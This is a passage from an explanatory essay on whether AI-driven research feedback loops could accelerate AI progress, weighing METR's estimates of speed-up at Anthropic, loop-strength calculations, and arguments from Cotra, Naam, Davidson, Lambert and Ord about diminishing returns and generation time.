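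A simple calculation shows how quickly the feedback loop could accelerate progress. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved as much as they would have in about two years at the old rate, and the pace doubled. Suppose the pace doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress. Starting from twice the old rate and speeding up smoothly, progress would reach about six and a half times the old rate after one year. Five months after that, it would become infinitely fast, so something would have to stop the acceleration before then.

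Lifland and colleagues reach similar dates by several methods. One extrapolates how much each ECI point adds to the speed-up from AI, an amount they think must have risen recently. By this method, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in July 2027 if AI was not yet helping noticeably a year ago, or in December 2027 if the staff's own reports of their speed-up are accurate.

Their main model gives a median date of February 2027 when they keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress to 1.7 times its normal rate by November 2026. The date moves later when they also require a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May. Although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November are accelerating even faster. The forecast is evidently sensitive to how the speed-up began, and METR could say little about that in public.

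### A loop can double progress and still be too weak

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised an older version of this kind of extrapolation. Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months. If so, a cleverer designer should double it faster, and an AI that designed its own successor would soon lead to very rapid improvement. Thorstad replies that the industry kept up this pace only by putting in more and more people and money, so the record is weak evidence of what constant effort could achieve.

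Anthropic's progress doubled while it was still adding staff and chips, so the doubling alone doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if it stopped adding them.

The result of multiplying the three terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition works like Yudkowsky's *k*. In their calibration it is 0.56. If new staff and chips make algorithms 1% more efficient, better AI then adds another 0.56%, that gain adds 0.31%, and so on. The total is

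1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

A feedback loop with just over half the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually make software progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. Progress would stay at that pace as long as staff and chips kept growing as before, and would slow if they stopped growing.

That is close to what METR's estimates imply. If AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and software used to supply half of that progress, software must now be improving about 2.4 times as fast. A loop strength of 0.58 would explain this. The loop could be weaker, since growing training compute also makes AI researchers better. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a strength of about 0.36 would be enough.

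Naam's figures correspond to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Even with growing training compute, a loop that weak would speed up software progress by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. This fits the lower of METR's two estimates, which includes other companies' models, but not its main one. If METR's main estimate is right, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thinks. It could still be much weaker than Cotra's extrapolation requires, though it could be that strong if the pace is still rising.

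Naam and Cotra therefore differ mainly over how much research effort the next gain in capability will add. Naam assumes it will add about as little as the available data suggest past gains did. Cotra's extrapolation depends on it adding enough to more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, even without faster growth in staff or chips. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but one year of acceleration isn't enough to establish Cotra's.

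Cotra acknowledges that her assumption is demanding, because faster research uses up ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If research effort used to triple each year, it now has to grow about 14-fold a year (3^2.4) to keep software progress at 2.4 times its old rate. Staff and chips still supply a factor of three, so AI has to multiply research effort by nearly five every year, and by more than that for progress to accelerate further.

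Self-reported uplift from AI at Anthropic rose from about fourfold in March to about twelvefold in October, a growth rate of 6.6-fold a year. But those figures are for labour, and if experiments matter as much as labour, research effort grew only about 2.6-fold a year because of AI, which wouldn't be enough to maintain the pace of progress. The March and October figures came from different questions to different people, and one is a median and the other an average, so this is far from proof that progress will slow. The calculation does show that even a very large uplift isn't enough unless it keeps growing quickly.

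Tom Davidson's reading of the evidence falls between Naam's and Cotra's. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he treats how soon AI will automate research and whether progress will accelerate afterwards as separate questions. METR's findings led him to expect automation much sooner and to think an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely.

He now thinks that gains in AI capability increase research labour much more strongly than he had believed, because AI added far more labour than he would have expected from two years of progress. He has changed his mind only slightly about whether more labour leads to more research. METR's result is evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps at all. But it doesn't test the more moderate view he finds plausible, in which a shortage of chips caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

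Davidson also points out that doubting AI's role doesn't fully settle the question in the sceptic's favour. If progress did double but AI labour wasn't the reason, some other input must have grown faster, or research must have become more productive than people thought. More productive research would strengthen the loop. He thinks the matter "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues.

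### Whether more AI researchers keep finding improvements

Whether the loop strengthens or weakens depends partly on what happens as a company assigns more agents to the same problem. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare automated research to picking apples: agents quickly strip the low branches, after which adding more agents yields very little, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher.

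In July 2026, METR measured this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that interviews with contributors suggested human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. METR compared this with the cost of an agent, including the inference compute to run it and the chips for its experiments. The contest's maintainer judged whether the agent's changes were good enough to accept.

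METR calls the point where the two are equal the *expenditure horizon*. Suppose an agent cuts training time by 2% for the first $1,000 and by another 1% for the next $1,000, and then finds nothing more. People would need $7,500 to achieve the same 3%, so the expenditure horizon is $7,500. A company should use the agent if its budget is smaller than that, and people if it is larger.

In METR's test, the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Spending on people kept producing results for much longer.

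Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which AI reduces the compute needed to run models, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. This loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even if better models alone would not. But it contributes almost nothing if additional copies of the AI researchers soon stop finding anything.

However, the test covers only one task, and the agent's results come from a single run. Contestants had already worked hard to speed up the same program, so few easy improvements were probably left. An AI company's code changes constantly and probably has more of them. The test also measures the effect of spending more on the same agent, whereas the main feedback loop depends on better agents. A more capable model could find further improvements after the earlier one had run out.

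In Interconnects, Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement" across AI research as a whole. Models will become central to building their successors, he expects, but the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more of the work will be wasted or repeated. He also expects a "complexity brake", because making a leading model means combining many narrow tasks, and getting better at each one doesn't improve the whole at the same rate.

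Lambert wrote this in March 2026, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic appeared. The NanoGPT results fit his account of waste. Anthropic's scores fit it less well, because he expected progress to look closer to linear than exponential. Even a straight line on the ECI means exponential growth in what algorithms and chips achieve together, which doubles with every 4.5 points, and Anthropic's line has become steeper. This could still be a one-time increase, with friction preventing any further speed-up.

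Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This finding is more relevant to a frontier company than results from a contest with a small model, but the analysis behind it is among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the constraint on the feedback loop could suddenly disappear. According to Smith, Patel compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel thinks that AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to connect ideas from different areas, and that it also lets models practise on problems with checkable answers.

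The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI will remain as weak at research as it is today. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a few ECI points might suddenly be worth much more than 9% each. But checking a proof takes little computation, while testing a new training method at large scale can take thousands of chips for weeks. AI could match the best researchers at having ideas and still have to wait for its experiments. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for research that a company can test with little computation, such as making existing code run faster, but METR's agent ran out of improvements in that kind of work.

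### How long each generation takes

Even a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself takes time to complete each cycle. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most models neglect this. Ord calls the time one AI system takes to produce a better one the *generation time*.

Many models of the feedback loop use an equation of the form

dA/dt = kA^p

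where A is capability or efficiency, k is a constant and p sets how strongly progress feeds on itself. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since real processes run into limits. But the equation makes it look as if any growth faster than exponential must head towards such a date, which he shows to be wrong. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, growth is faster than any exponential, yet A stays finite however long one waits.

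Suppose each new AI system is twice as efficient as the last and takes half as long to produce. If the first takes three months, the second takes six weeks, the third takes three weeks, and so on, then an endless series of doublings fits into six months. This requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. If it stays at three months, there are only four generations in a year, no matter how large each improvement is.

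Ord concludes that growth towards infinity is somewhat less likely than recent economic models suggest. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when companies can't shorten the generation time any further. Every new system needs some training, testing and installation before it can do research, and experiments take time too.

This limits how far the simple version of Cotra's extrapolation can go, but it doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff. If the generation time stays fixed at three months, and successive systems are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as efficient as the ones before them, efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a year. Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, as Eth and Davidson point out, so some cycles could be much shorter than a full training run. Ord's argument is strongest against a takeoff within days or weeks, like the one Yudkowsky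 described in 2008, and much weaker against one that takes a year.

Ord also notes that in many of the economic models, the number of AI researchers running on the same chips grows but their intelligence does not. He treats such models as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. If adding copies brings diminishing returns as quickly as METR's test suggests, most of the loop's strength would have to come from these more intelligent successors, which the models leave out.

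### What AI companies could publish

The companies already have most of the figures needed to determine how strong the loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of their models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. The threshold falls from 15% to 7% if that progress is tenfold rather than threefold.

They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents that do research. If the agents account for 2% of the total, a self-sustaining loop is very unlikely at present. If they account for 40%, Naam's figure is probably out of date. Their list also includes more direct evidence, such as the share of technical advances that came from AI and how much progress the same money buys when spent on agents, people or both.

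The cheapest item is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would show how much labour and compute each matter now, and so how far to discount an engineer's fourfold uplift. They would be less useful for predicting what happens with a thousand times the labour, because doubling the researchers would have nearly the same effect under a mild bottleneck as under a severe one.
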